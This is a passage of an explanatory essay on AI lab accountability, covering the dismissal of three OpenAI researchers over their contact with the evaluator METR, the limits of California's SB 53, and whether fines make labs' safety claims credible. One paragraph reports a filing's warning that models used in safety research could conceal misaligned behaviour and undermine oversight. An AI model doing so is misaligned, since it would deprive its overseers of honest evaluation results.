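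The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their version of events on October 8 in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, though their individual explanations differ.

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said.
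- Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. The letter describes him as checking with his managers and removing sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

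Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak may have told METR something that OpenAI's rules didn't allow, while believing that his job required it. The main disagreement is over whether those rules were clear. OpenAI calls them "clear policies", whereas Korbak and colleagues write that the investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". A dated copy of the rules on contact with evaluators would do much to settle this, and OpenAI could publish one without revealing what anyone told METR.

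The dispute matters beyond the three jobs because METR's investigation depended on what OpenAI let it see. Blumenthal, citing the New York Times, wrote that the company had dictated the terms and provided data from only one week of the agents' activity. An outside evaluator in that position relies heavily on a helpful contact inside the company. If other employees conclude that a contact lost his job for being too helpful, they will probably tell evaluators less, whether or not that was the real reason.

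SB 53 probably wouldn't have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, since METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. It might have protected concerns he raised with his managers, but the public accounts don't establish that he made a report of the kind the law covers.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four organisations that signed embedded-assessment agreements with the company in November. Their other fear, that colleagues would stop speaking up, is harder to test. They note that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition on pacing AI development, so open disagreement was hardly rare before October. A sharp fall in signatures on the next such petition would be a warning sign, though it might also mean that fewer employees agreed with the petition.

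### Does the threat of a penalty make a lab's word more reliable?

A lab that can be punished for lying has a reason to tell the truth about a review that nobody else can see. By this argument, the statement "our committee approved the model under our framework" became more credible in California on January 1, 2026.

How much a penalty adds to a statement's credibility depends on its size and the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false statement about Model M lets the invented lab keep a contract worth $50 million, and there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out. A $1 million fine would then cost the lab only $100,000 on average. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make the lie unprofitable. If the lab had a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million for misleading the Commission, which would be enough. The Californian fine would deter mostly by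 creating bad publicity and evidence that other plaintiffs could use.

A company with public shareholders has more to lose, because investors can sue over false statements that cost them money, and their losses aren't capped at $1 million. That may help explain why Anthropic's filing for its share sale was so frank about risk. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* (2026) reports a warning that models used for research and safety evaluations could conceal misaligned behaviour and undermine oversight. Such a warning protects the company, but investors can't learn from it whether the company's reviewers caught anything.

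The main objection is that penalties for false statements encourage vague ones. It is hard to prove that a lab lacks "robust governance". Goldman Sachs told investors that it had "extensive procedures and controls" for conflicts of interest, and shareholders sued after the financial crisis, arguing that the bank had serious conflicts it hadn't disclosed. In 2023, after more than a decade of litigation, an appeals court ruled that the shareholders couldn't sue as a class, largely because the statements were too generic to have kept the share price up.

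SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it requires a lab to follow a framework that the lab itself writes. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. A more precise framework would have left less to argue about, which gives labs a reason to write vague ones.

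California's suit against OpenAI will test how far vagueness protects a company, since the state is challenging broad assurances about control and oversight. Legislators could also make it harder to be vague by requiring companies to answer specific questions. If a law required the date of the vote, the number of members present and any conditions, the invented lab would have to give answers specific enough to be proven false, and a customer with an invoice from Monday could disprove one of them.

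Until insiders or legal proceedings reveal more, readers can give some weight to how specific a lab's statements are. If a lab announces a 5–0 vote at 4:10 on Tuesday and that is false, any employee who was in the room could contradict it, as could any prosecutor who later talks to them. Dishonest labs therefore have more reason to avoid such details, but honest labs with cautious lawyers may avoid them too, so a vague statement is only weak evidence that something went wrong.
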